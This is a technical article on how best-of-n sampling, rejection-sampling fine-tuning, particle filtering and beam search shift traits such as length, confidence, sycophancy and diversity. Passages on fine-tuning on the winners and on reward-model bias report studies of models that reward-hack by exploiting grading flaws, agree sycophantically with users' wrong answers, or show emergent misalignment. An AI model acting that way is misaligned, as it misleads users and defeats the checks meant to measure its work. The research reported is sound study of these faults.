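A human preference dataset is in effect a record of best-of-2 with a person as the scorer. In almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Choosing the preferred answer instead of picking one at random adds 16 words on average, or 9%. In a set of comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words, so choosing the winner adds 43 words, or 15%. Both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't distort these figures. But the two answers usually come from different language models, so they may differ in length more than two answers from one base model would.

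Reward models show the same association. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 for a reward model trained to have no length bias. If reward and length had this correlation among answers to a single prompt, and both followed bell curves, best-of-16 would select answers about two-thirds of a standard deviation longer than average. Neither paper's correlation is enough to forecast the actual effect unless it also holds among answers to the same prompt.

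*RRM* (2024) compares two reward models by using each to select the best of n answers. At both n = 8 and n = 64, the ordinary model picked longer answers than the one trained to be less sensitive to superficial features. The ordinary model therefore gave extra credit for length or for something that accompanies it.

None of these results shows that scorers reward length directly. Pairs of answers that differ only in length are hard to make, because extra words usually add content. The evidence is therefore mostly correlational, and some of the added length may be useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measured a link between length and sycophancy in answers from eight language models, so selecting with a scorer that responds to either will tend to change both. The paper recommends that anyone who corrects a bias in a reward model report the resulting changes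 in length, confidence and sycophancy under best-of-n or training.

### Expressed confidence

The available scores suggest which way best-of-n sampling would shift expressed confidence, but they don't come from a best-of-n test. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a reward model's average scores for statements expressing different degrees of certainty: 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and −1.86 for hedged statements.

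If the same order holds among answers to one prompt, selection should make hedged answers rarer. It shouldn't keep making answers more emphatic, because plain statements score higher than emphatic ones. Emphatic answers could become more common at small n, when they mostly replace hedged ones, and then less common at large n, as plain answers replace them. The wrong answer in the notebook problem also became more common and then less common as n grew.

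The low scores for hedging suggest a direct penalty, although hedged answers may also be less informative. Human annotators also tended to reject hedged text, though they had no general preference for emphatic text. Removing the hedges would give users less warning of mistakes on questions that the base model often gets wrong.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

Developers also use best-of-n to choose training examples, a practice called rejection sampling. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how it affects four faults. They first trained open models to show one fault each:

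- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem;
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is graded;
- emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice;
- reliance on a spurious correlation, such as an irrelevant cue in a restaurant review.

Each faulty model then produced several answers per prompt. A separate 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose the best one, and the faulty model was trained on the chosen answers. Each fault had 20 runs, five with each of four language models. As a control without selection, Africa and Mani trained the same four models on a single answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token.

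| Fault | Fell after training on winners | Average change | Fell after training without selection | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 runs | +1.5 points | 6 of 20 runs | −0.7 points |
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |

Selecting with a single scorer can raise one trait and lower another, as in the first two rows, because each trait has its own covariance with the score. Suppose a scorer rewards only how helpful an answer sounds. Agreeing with the user's arithmetic sounds helpful, while a program that games its tests looks odd. If agreement has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, test-gaming has a correlation of −0.2, and the score and traits are jointly normal, best-of-16 raises agreement by 0.53 standard deviations and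 lowers test-gaming by 0.35.

However, the control casts doubt on this explanation of the actual results. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell slightly more without selection, so the training itself probably caused their decline. This part of the change belongs to the second term of the Price equation. Subtracting the control leaves a rise in every fault, the largest being 2.2 points for sycophancy. The subtraction is rough because the most probable answer may differ systematically from a random draw.

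Sycophancy is therefore the only fault where the experiment gives much reason to suspect the scorer. Even here, the difference between 2 and 6 runs out of 20 could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.24). Africa and Mani report p = 0.0004 for 2 out of 20 against an even split, but that test treats repetitions with the same language model as independent and counts any run with no change as a rise.

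Their explanation for the contrast doesn't depend on the scorer. They suggest that training a model on its own outputs reinforces stable behaviour and weakens unstable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

### Reinforcement learning and preference training

Training on a score can change a trait far more than selection can. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that used bold text in 0.37% of its answers. Direct preference optimization raised this to 4.2%, a version of it that repeatedly collected new answers to 26.9%, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO to 22.7%. Since best-of-n can at most multiply a rate by n, it would need at least 62 candidates to match PPO, even with a scorer that ranked every answer with bold text first. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported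 Regularization* (2025), PPO also lengthened answers until they approached the maximum the model could generate.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can even push a trait in opposite directions. Repeating users' mistakes about poems became rarer under best-of-n with the Claude 2 reward model, but Sharma and colleagues found that it became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Flattering feedback also became more common in training. Training started from a different model and used its own mix of prompts, so the difference is compatible with the covariance formula. Still, best-of-n on one base model can be a misleading guide to training another.

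The results on confidence also vary between studies. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained with human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while base and instruction-tuned models did the reverse. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with a newer reward model, its expressed confidence did not change. It rose only when they added a penalty for length.

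Preference training may contribute less to sycophancy than researchers have often assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

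Where preference training does increase sycophancy, many examples may each contribute a little. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophancy grew with the number of randomly chosen comparisons used in training. Matching the fully trained model's sycophancy took at least 75,000 comparisons, yet the researchers could discard over 70% of the full dataset without reducing sycophancy. The increase therefore looks more like a correlated response than the result of a few bad examples that reward agreement.

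### Traits that should stay the same

In theory, selection doesn't change a trait that is equally common at every score level within each prompt, such as the language of the answer if it always matches that of the question. Zero correlation with the score isn't enough, as the example of fabricated citations showed. Africa and Mani checked this for several of the scoring methods in their main experiments, which relied on a model's own probabilities, its own judgments or a separate ranking model. In one case, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% across tenths of the scores. Selection by that score can't move the rate outside this range unless n is large enough to pick out a small part of the top tenth. Most of the other curves were similarly flat, which is a further reason to attribute the larger changes in those experiments to training.

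A trait that nearly all or almost no answers have will also barely change at moderate n, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. The same factor appears in the formula for the ideal result of training. SmolLM3, one of the models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, scored 91.8% on a test of agreement with users' opinions both before and after preference training. At that rate, p(1 − p) is at most 0.075, compared with 0.25 for an even split. A high starting rate doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay the same, since another model rose from 84.8% to 92.0% on the same test.

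With a very large n, best-of-n can select rare exceptions if they score highest, but only if the base model produces them at all. Sharma and colleagues asked a model to agree with users' misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers for each one, and selected with an ideal scorer that always ranks a truthful answer above a sycophantic one. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 25% of the time, which can happen with this scorer only when none of the 4,096 answers is truthful. With the Claude 2 reward model, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. So in roughly half of all cases with these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

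## What happens when selection is repeated on unfinished outputs?

Depending on how the program converts scores into weights, repeated selection can favour outputs that look good at every stage over outputs that end well. Each round also removes some openings by chance, so the outputs left at the end may all share one opening, along with its style and method.

### The particle method

The theory is most complete for sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also called particle filtering. Statisticians have used it since the 1990s to estimate hidden quantities from noisy measurements. With a language model, SMC works on N partial outputs, called particles, at once.

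1. Extend: the base model adds a step to every particle.
2. Weight: the scorer rates each particle, and the program converts the score into a weight.
3. Resample: the program fills N places by drawing from the current particles, with chances proportional to their weights. It can draw the same particle several times.
4. Repeat until the outputs are complete, then return one of them, either drawn by weight or chosen for its score.

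The third step is called multinomial resampling if the program fills each place with an independent draw. With 16 places, a particle with 40% of the total weight gets 6.4 copies on average, and one with 2% has a 72% chance of getting none. *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (Xue, Finke and Johansen, 2025) describes resampling as selection and extension as mutation.

On mathematics problems the method usually beats best-of-n. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a budget of 64 outputs per problem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 74.4% with particles, 58.6% with best-of-n and 65.7% with a parallel version of beam search. For a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the figures were closer: 87.0%, 83.0% and 85.4% respectively. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample,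 Repeat*, ran SMC and best-of-32 a hundred times each on every MATH500 problem. SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, so its higher average doesn't come from only a few of them.

### The distribution the particles approximate

Let p be the base model's probability for an output with steps x₁ to x_T, and let G_t be the weight that the program gives to the prefix ending at step t. The particles approximate the distribution

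target(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁, …, x_T) × G₁(x₁) × G₂(x₁, x₂) × … × G_T(x₁, …, x_T) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Feynman–Kac distribution, after the physicist Richard Feynman and the mathematician Mark Kac. An output's base probability is multiplied by the weights of all its prefixes, including those from early rounds.

Pierre Del Moral's *Feynman–Kac Formulae* (2004) is the standard reference on what happens as N grows. The average of any bounded trait over the weighted particles converges to its average under the target. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this result with four conditions: the model can generate every output that the target includes, the weights have an upper limit, the particles extend independently after resampling, and the program computes the weights exactly. The variance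 of the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so using four times as many particles halves the typical error.

The theorem guarantees convergence to the distribution the weights define, which may not favor correct answers. It also describes large populations of particles. Wahl and colleagues give 100 to 100,000 as the usual range in statistics, while experiments with language models often use 32 or fewer.

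### Two weighting rules that choose different outputs

Let s_t be the score of a prefix after step t, and let β be a positive number that sets the strength of selection. A program can weight each prefix by its score, exp(β·s_t), or by the change in its score, exp(β·(s_t − s_{t−1})). Under the change rule, the intermediate scores cancel:

exp(β(s₁ − s₀)) × exp(β(s₂ − s₁)) × exp(β(s₃ − s₂)) = exp(β(s₃ − s₀))

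The starting score s₀ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every output, and only the final score affects the target. This target is the distribution that ideal training on the final score would produce, with β equal to one over the training penalty. Under the every-step rule, the scores don't cancel, so the target depends on the sum of all of them.

Suppose the base model solves a problem in one of two ways, each half the time. One solution starts with routine algebra and ends a little doubtfully. The other starts with an unexplained substitution that turns out to work.

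| | Score after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy solution | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Odd solution | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Both rules use the same base model, the same scorer and β = 5. The every-step rule multiplies the odds of the tidy solution by exp(5 × 0.7), or 33, so the tidy solution has a 97% probability under the target. The change rule multiplies the odds of the odd solution by exp(5 × 0.2), or 2.7, so the odd solution has a 73% probability under its target.

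Researchers who steer other generative models face the same choice. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) requires the product of the prefix weights to equal the exponential of the final reward. *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman-Kac steering* (2025) lists four weighting rules and notes that only the one based on score differences meets this requirement exactly. The others, including one that uses only the current score, are heuristics.

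Puri and colleagues use the every-step rule. They treat each score as the probability that a step is acceptable and multiply the scores to get the probability that every step is acceptable. This makes sense for a proof, where one bad step invalidates the whole, if the scorer judges only the newest step. But their best-performing version gives the scorer the whole partial answer each time, so early steps that raise the score can raise it again in every later round.

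They also argue that sampling works better than search with an imperfect scorer, because a high-scoring particle usually doesn't take over the whole population at once. That is true of a single round, but the effect can become very large over many rounds. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this weighting, attributed to Puri and colleagues, that uses the logarithm of the odds as the score. A prefix that the PRM rates at r then has a weight of r/(1 − r), which is 9 for a rating of 0.9 and 4 for a rating of 0.8. If that gap persists for ten rounds, the every-step rule favours the higher-rated output by a factor of about 3,300, while the change rule favours it by a factor of 2.25.

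Because of this cancellation, designers can choose intermediate scores that guide the search without changing the target. Statisticians call such a score a twist function. According to *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), the best twist function is the average final weight that the base model's own continuations of a prefix would receive. If the final weight is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this average is the probability that the base model will finish the prefix correctly. Computing this average exactly is usually infeasible, so *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains a model to approximate it.

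### When there are too few particles

Under the change rule, the odd solution can still be lost if the population is small. After the first step, the tidy solution scores 0.5 higher, which gives it 12 times the odd solution's weight. The odd solution makes up for this in later steps, but only if a copy of it survives until then.

Suppose the particles start evenly divided between the two solutions, the program resamples after the first and second steps, and it draws the final output by weight. These are the chances of getting the odd solution under the change rule:

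| Particles | Odd solution lost in the first round | Odd solution returned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 21% |
| 16 | 28% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 73% |

With four particles, the change rule mostly returns the solution with the lower final score, and its results are closer to the every-step rule's than to its own target.

Golowich and colleagues studied how many particles are enough. They weight each prefix by the ratio of its new score to its old one, which cancels in the same way. If the scorer knows the exact probability of success from every prefix, the error is at most

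H √(C/N)

where H is the number of steps and C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the probability of success. The error is the largest difference between the probability that SMC gives to any set of outputs and the probability under the target. With 24 steps and C = 2, the formula guarantees an error below 10 percentage points only from about 115,000 particles. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula gives an upper limit.

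However, the number of particles must still grow somewhat with length. Golowich and colleagues prove that in the worst case, SMC needs at least on the order of √H particles even with a perfect scorer, although a single particle would then be enough if the program drew each step in proportion to its base probability times its score. SMC needs more because it makes particles compete for places. If the scores can be wrong by a constant factor, any method that chooses survivors without looking at later scores needs at least about log H / log log H particles. That bound grows very slowly, but it means that no fixed number of particles works for every length.

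### The Price equation, round by round

In each round, resampling produces the covariance term of the Price equation and continuation produces the second term. When the four candidates, which ranged from 100 to 400 words, each grew by a tenth, selection raised the average length by 50 words immediately and by another 5 through that growth.

Partial answers behave similarly. A wordy opening tends to lead to more wordy text, so part of the effect of selecting it appears only later. The covariance measured at resampling doesn't include that part.

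We can calculate the total effect of selection on a trait of the finished output by assigning each prefix the average value the trait would have if the base model completed it without further selection. Extending a prefix doesn't change this value on average, because the value already averages over all possible extensions. The second term is therefore zero in expectation, and the total change in the trait is the sum of the covariances from all the rounds.

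In the notebook problem, the trait of interest is whether the output ends at 100. The two correct openings lead there with probability 0.9 and the opening at 116 never does. Let the weight in the first round be the PRM's score for the opening, and in the second round the final score divided by the opening's score. With a very large number of particles, accuracy changes as follows:

| Stage | Expected final accuracy |
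|---|---|
| Before selection | 63.0% |
| After weighting the openings | 62.4% |
| After weighting the finished outputs | 66.0% |

The first round does slight harm because the opening at 116 scores 0.75, above the average of 0.735. A PRM improves accuracy in a given round only if the weights it gives that round's particles have a positive covariance with the base model's probability of finishing them correctly. Checking this requires generating many completions of each prefix, which takes a lot of compute but is possible on a sample of problems.

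### Losing ancestry by chance

Resampling reduces variety even if the scorer gives every particle the same weight. Each new particle is then a copy of a parent drawn independently, with equal probability, from the N existing particles, so any two new particles have the same parent with probability 1/N. The probability that two particles descend from different original particles therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N in each round, and after t rounds it is (1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

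| Rounds | 4 particles | 16 particles | 64 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 8 | 10% | 60% | 88% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 21% | 69% |

Biologists use the same formula for the loss of genetic variation in a small population without selection. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, the family trees produced by multinomial resampling in large populations approach Kingman's coalescent, the standard model of ancestry for genes that selection doesn't affect. In that model, the population's last common ancestor lived about 2N generations ago on average, which would be about 32 rounds for 16 particles.

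Unequal weights speed up the loss. If particle i has a share Wᵢ of the total weight, two new particles have the same parent with probability ΣWᵢ². Statisticians call the inverse of this sum the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / ΣWᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all N particles have equal weight and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Four particles with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ESS of 1.9. If 16 particles are resampled in each of 24 rounds, with an ESS of 8 each time and weights unrelated to ancestry, the probability that two survivors descend from different original particles is 4%. Many programs therefore resample only when the ESS falls below N/2.

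The ESS indicates how much ancestry the next resampling will destroy, but not how much has already been lost. Ahmadi and colleagues point out in *Keep the Lineages Alive* that multinomial resampling makes all the weights equal again, so the ESS returns to its maximum even if every particle is a copy of the same one. To measure how much ancestry survives, a program has to label the first particles and count the distinct labels that remain. Lineage collapse means that only one label is left.

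When an opening survives selection and is copied, any trait fixed in it is copied too. Suppose 8 of 16 openings set up an equation and the other 8 build a table. Both approaches score equally well, and continuations never switch between them. After 24 rounds of selection with equal weights, equations still make up 50% of outputs on average over many runs. But the standard deviation between runs is 44 percentage points, because by then most or all of the outputs in a run usually share one approach.

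A correlated response would push the trait in the same direction each time. An experimenter has to repeat the search on the same prompt with fresh random draws to tell the two effects apart. In this example, the average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 4 points, so a consistent shift of 15 points would be clear. The 16 outputs of a single run aren't enough to show this, because they may all share one opening.

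A user who receives one output drawn by weight is no more likely to get an equation than before. Losing solutions by chance matters to that user only because it leaves fewer different solutions for the final choice. It matters more when someone takes a majority vote over the survivors or trains a model on all of them, because their agreement may come from having started as copies of the same unfinished output.

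### Measured losses

*Keep the Lineages Alive* counts the surviving lineages for two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words block by block rather than strictly from left to right. The experiment used 16 particles and eight blocks, and weighted each particle by the model's own confidence in the words it had chosen. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, an average of 5.2 original lineages survived with LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 with Dream-7B.

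Chance alone can't explain this loss of diversity. With equal weights, one multinomial resampling removes 5.7 of 16 particles on average, but these runs lost between 9.1 and 11.7. After eight equal-weight rounds, two randomly chosen particles would still have different ancestors 60% of the time, yet Dream-7B's population had nearly always collapsed to a single lineage. Very uneven weights probably caused most of the loss.

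Ahmadi and colleagues then changed the resampling so that low-weight particles survived more often. On GSM8K with Dream-7B, the number of surviving lineages rose from 1.1 to 4.4, and the share of problems with at least one correct output rose from 78.5% to 89.9%. The lineages lost under the original resampling had therefore included correct solutions that the surviving ones didn't replace. Keeping more lineages doesn't always raise that share. With LLaDA-1.5, spreading the draws more evenly raised the number of survivors from 5.2 to 6.2, but the share stayed at 90.8%.

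Even if a correct output survives the search, the program may not choose it as the final answer. In an earlier paper, *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, the same group (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested three ordinary language models on five benchmarks. A gentler resampling rule increased the share of problems with at least one correct output in 13 of 15 settings. But when the program drew its final answer by weight, accuracy rose in only seven settings and fell in six. The weights undervalued some correct solutions both during the search and at the end.

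### Overconfident early scores

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) blame much of the loss on PRMs that give high scores too early. They took 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems and completed each one repeatedly to estimate its probability of ending correctly. The PRM's scores were consistently higher than these estimates.

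Overestimation is harmful when it exaggerates the differences between prefixes, but not when it multiplies every weight by the same factor, because resampling depends only on the ratios between weights. Suppose two prefixes have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the PRM rates them at 0.90 and 0.98. If the weight is r/(1 − r), accurate scores would give the better prefix 1.5 times the weight of the other, but the inflated scores give it 5.4 times the weight.

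Giannone and colleagues set each weight to the exponential of its score. If the scores ranged only from 0 to 1, no weight could be more than about 2.7 times another, and the ESS could never fall below about 79% of N. They observed much lower values, so their scores must cover a wider range. Runs with a low ESS tended to be less accurate, but this is weak evidence that a low ESS reduces accuracy, since difficult problems could lower both.

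Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, provides a more direct test. During the first half of the search, if the ESS is at or below N/2, the program divides all scores by a temperature of

(N / ESS) × (1 − t/T)

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. With 32 particles and an ESS of 4, the temperature is 8 at the start and 6 a quarter of the way through. At a temperature of 8, a weight ratio of 99 to 1 shrinks to 1.8 to 1. An optional look-ahead writes one more step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score and then deletes the step.

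The table gives accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaged over populations of 2 to 32 and over five runs.

| Model and year of exam | Best-of-n | Standard particles | Entropic | Entropic with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2% | 9.0% | 11.2% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2% | 21.6% | 21.0% | not reported |
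| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8% | 19.8% | 25.1% | not reported |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0% | 12.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8% | 16.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8% | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4% | 18.6% | 20.8% | 23.0% |

The entropic version beat standard particle filtering in six of eight cases. Each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and several of the differences are smaller than that. On 128 problems from the easier MATH500, the method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model solved just one more problem.

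In Giannone and colleagues' AIME results, their method helps more with larger populations, at least up to 32 particles, although they write that it helps most with few particles. They also report averages weighted toward large or small populations. In all eight cases, the gain over standard particle filtering is larger in the average weighted toward large populations, and in four of them the average weighted toward small populations shows a loss. With two or four particles, there may be too little variety to preserve.

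Output length seems to matter more. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.0% of the 2025 problems with standard particle filtering, 18.9% with the entropic version and 13.3% with best-of-n. With 12,000 tokens, the figures were 26.6%, 38.9% and 28.8%. Standard particle filtering lost its lead over best-of-n at the higher limit, as one would expect if each additional round of selection removes more of the useful openings.

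Repeated selection also affected answer length, which was not a selection criterion. With the 12,000-token limit, standard particle filtering mostly produced short answers, while the entropic version produced both short and much longer ones. Random loss of lineages would have favoured short answers in some runs and long ones in others. A consistent preference for short answers suggests a correlated response, perhaps because the PRM gives higher scores to the openings of short solutions.

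These experiments don't establish why the entropic version works. Dividing the early scores by a temperature preserves more lineages, but it also changes the Feynman–Kac target by giving unreliable early scores less influence, and either effect could explain the gains. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the opposite on ten MATH500 problems, where making the PRM's scores more extreme often raised accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively. AIME solutions can have about ten times as many steps as MATH500 solutions, so strong early selection may help in a short search but hurt in a long one.

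## What does beam search select for?

Beam search selects for traits that raise the scores of unfinished outputs, even if those traits don't improve the finished outputs. When the score is the model's own probability, wide beams favour short, repetitive outputs that closely resemble one another. When the score comes from a process reward model, they favour solutions whose first steps look promising.

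### Probability and short outputs

An output's probability is a product with one factor below 1 for each token, so every additional token lowers it.

Suppose a translation model gives each token of its best translation a probability of 0.7. It gives the empty translation, which contains only the end-of-output marker, a probability of 0.001. The best translation is more probable than the empty one if it has 10 tokens (0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028) but less probable if it has 20 (about 0.0008). Random sampling would still produce the empty translation only about once in a thousand draws, because many other acceptable translations share the rest of the probability.

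A narrow beam seldom finds the empty translation, because it usually drops the end marker in the first round in favor of more probable first words. If the empty translation stays in the beam, its probability remains 0.001 while the probabilities of the other candidates shrink with every token. The probabilities of the candidates in any round add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 candidates can exceed 0.001, and a beam of width 1,000 is certain to keep the empty translation.

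Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often this happens in a real system. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and used exact search to find the model's most probable translation of each. Exact search is feasible because extending a prefix never raises its probability, so the program can abandon any prefix that is already less probable than a complete translation it has found.

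| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search worked well on this model because it didn't find the most probable translation.

Most of the loss in translation quality came from the length of the translations. On the 48% of sentences for which length-constrained exact search finished in reasonable time, Stahlberg and Byrne forced its translations to be the same length as those from beam search at width 10. Both methods then scored 37.0 BLEU. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, called length normalisation, raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Stahlberg and Byrne stress that this is still below 37.0 and conclude that normalisation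 does not fix a deeper fault in the model. But beam search with normalisation scored 36.3 at widths 10 and 30, so after normalisation a more thorough search did not lower the score.

Normalisation can also reward repetition. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model often gives the next repetition a probability close to 1. If a 20-token output with an average log-probability of −0.36 continues with 80 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.99, its average rises to −0.08. Wang and colleagues describe repetitive output as a general weakness of beam search.

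In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that the most probable output of even a perfectly trained model can be bad. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each bad output is more probable than any good abstract once that share exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰. With only 20 good abstracts, the share would have to exceed a third.

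Their measurements fit this account. The most probable output of LLaMA-7B, a base model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The most probable output was empty most often for open-ended requests, which have many good answers. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length, at values up to 12 tokens, the most probable outputs of a translation model and a story model were nearly always good, provided the length allowed a complete sentence. Fixing the length would not remove the LLaMA models' other faults, such as repeating the prompt.

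### An even spread of information

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for a hidden preference that could explain why narrow beams do so well. The surprisal of a token is u = −log P, which is high for unlikely tokens. They proved that greedy search, which is beam search of width 1, finds the output with the largest value of

log P(output) − λ Σ (u_t − lowest surprisal available at step t)²

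as λ grows without limit. A similar formula for sets of outputs gives wider beams. In the example above, the end marker has a surprisal of 6.9, while the likeliest first token has 0.36. The squared difference is about 43, so even λ = 0.01 is enough for the 20-token translation to beat the empty one.

Meister and colleagues connect this penalty with the uniform information density hypothesis, a psycholinguistic theory that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In their translation experiments, BLEU was higher where surprisal varied less. On 1,000 sentences, ordinary beam search's BLEU score fell from 36.4 at width 5 to 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. With the penalties they compared, or with length normalisation alone, the score at width 500 was between 35.1 and 36.4.

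This result is stronger evidence for avoiding very unlikely tokens than for spreading surprisal evenly. The two penalties that measured only evenness did worst of those tested, and Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because neither also penalises high surprisal. The success of length normalisation also shows that much of the collapse at width 500 has a simpler explanation, which is a bias toward short outputs.

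The preference may not suit other kinds of text. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (Jon, 2024) found some evidence that translation systems flatten the surprisal of poetry, although the overall results were inconclusive. In mathematics, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) found that correct solutions had uneven swings in information density. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the model's uncertainty declined smoothly over correct solutions and had unresolved spikes in wrong ones. Both reasoning papers measure the model's uncertainty about the next token instead of the surprisal of the token it chose, so they bear on the hypothesis only indirectly. Still, neither finds that uncertainty stays level throughout correct solutions.

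### Is a more probable answer more often correct?

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared the probability of answers with their correctness for eight ways of generating text and six benchmarks. Among answers to different prompts in a benchmark, the more probable ones tended to be correct more often, especially in mathematics. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness was often weak and could be positive or negative. It tended to be higher on prompts the model usually got right.

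Pooling prompts is misleading here, as it was for scores and length, because beam search only chooses between answers to the same prompt. When Zenn and Geiping changed each method's settings, including beam widths from 1 to 3, the outputs almost always became more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

They also derive a version of the covariance formula. If each output's probability is raised to the power α and rescaled, the average of any trait f changes with α at the rate

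Cov(f, log P)

where the covariance is taken over the reweighted outputs. This is the selection term of the Price equation for a small increase in α. If correctness has no covariance with log-probability among answers to a prompt, slightly stronger selection for probability leaves accuracy on that prompt unchanged.

Widening the beam sometimes lowers accuracy. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested probability-scored beam search on mathematics and science questions with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply above width 2 for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and more gently for models without reasoning training. For the other reasoning models, it levelled off or declined.

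A preference for short outputs doesn't easily explain the result for R1. Agarwal and colleagues found that R1's shorter solutions were correct more often than its longer ones on both easy problems (95% against 72%) and hard ones (61% against 48%). Mildly favouring short solutions should therefore have helped, unless beam search selected solutions much shorter than R1 normally writes.

### Solutions that start badly

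Selection by a PRM can drop the best solution because of its first step. Take the question of how likely it is to roll at least one six in four throws of a die. The answer is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. Suppose the base model has three openings, with these invented figures:

| Opening | PRM score | Chance that the base model finishes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1/6 four times | 0.80 | 0% |
| Add the chances of exactly one, two, three and four sixes | 0.75 | 40% |
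| Find the chance of no six | 0.55 | 95% |

The third opening gets a low score because it calculates something the question didn't ask for. A beam of width 2 drops it, which lowers the average chance that an opening leads to a correct answer from 45% to 20%. If the search then continues each of the two remaining openings twice and scores the finished answers perfectly, it returns a correct one 64% of the time. Finishing all three openings once and choosing with the same perfect scoring would succeed 97% of the time, with three continuations instead of four.

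A beam of width 3 would also have kept the third opening. A wider beam can therefore keep good solutions that an unreliable early score ranks too low. But when the score is probability, a wider beam also makes the search better at finding the most probable output, which may be empty.

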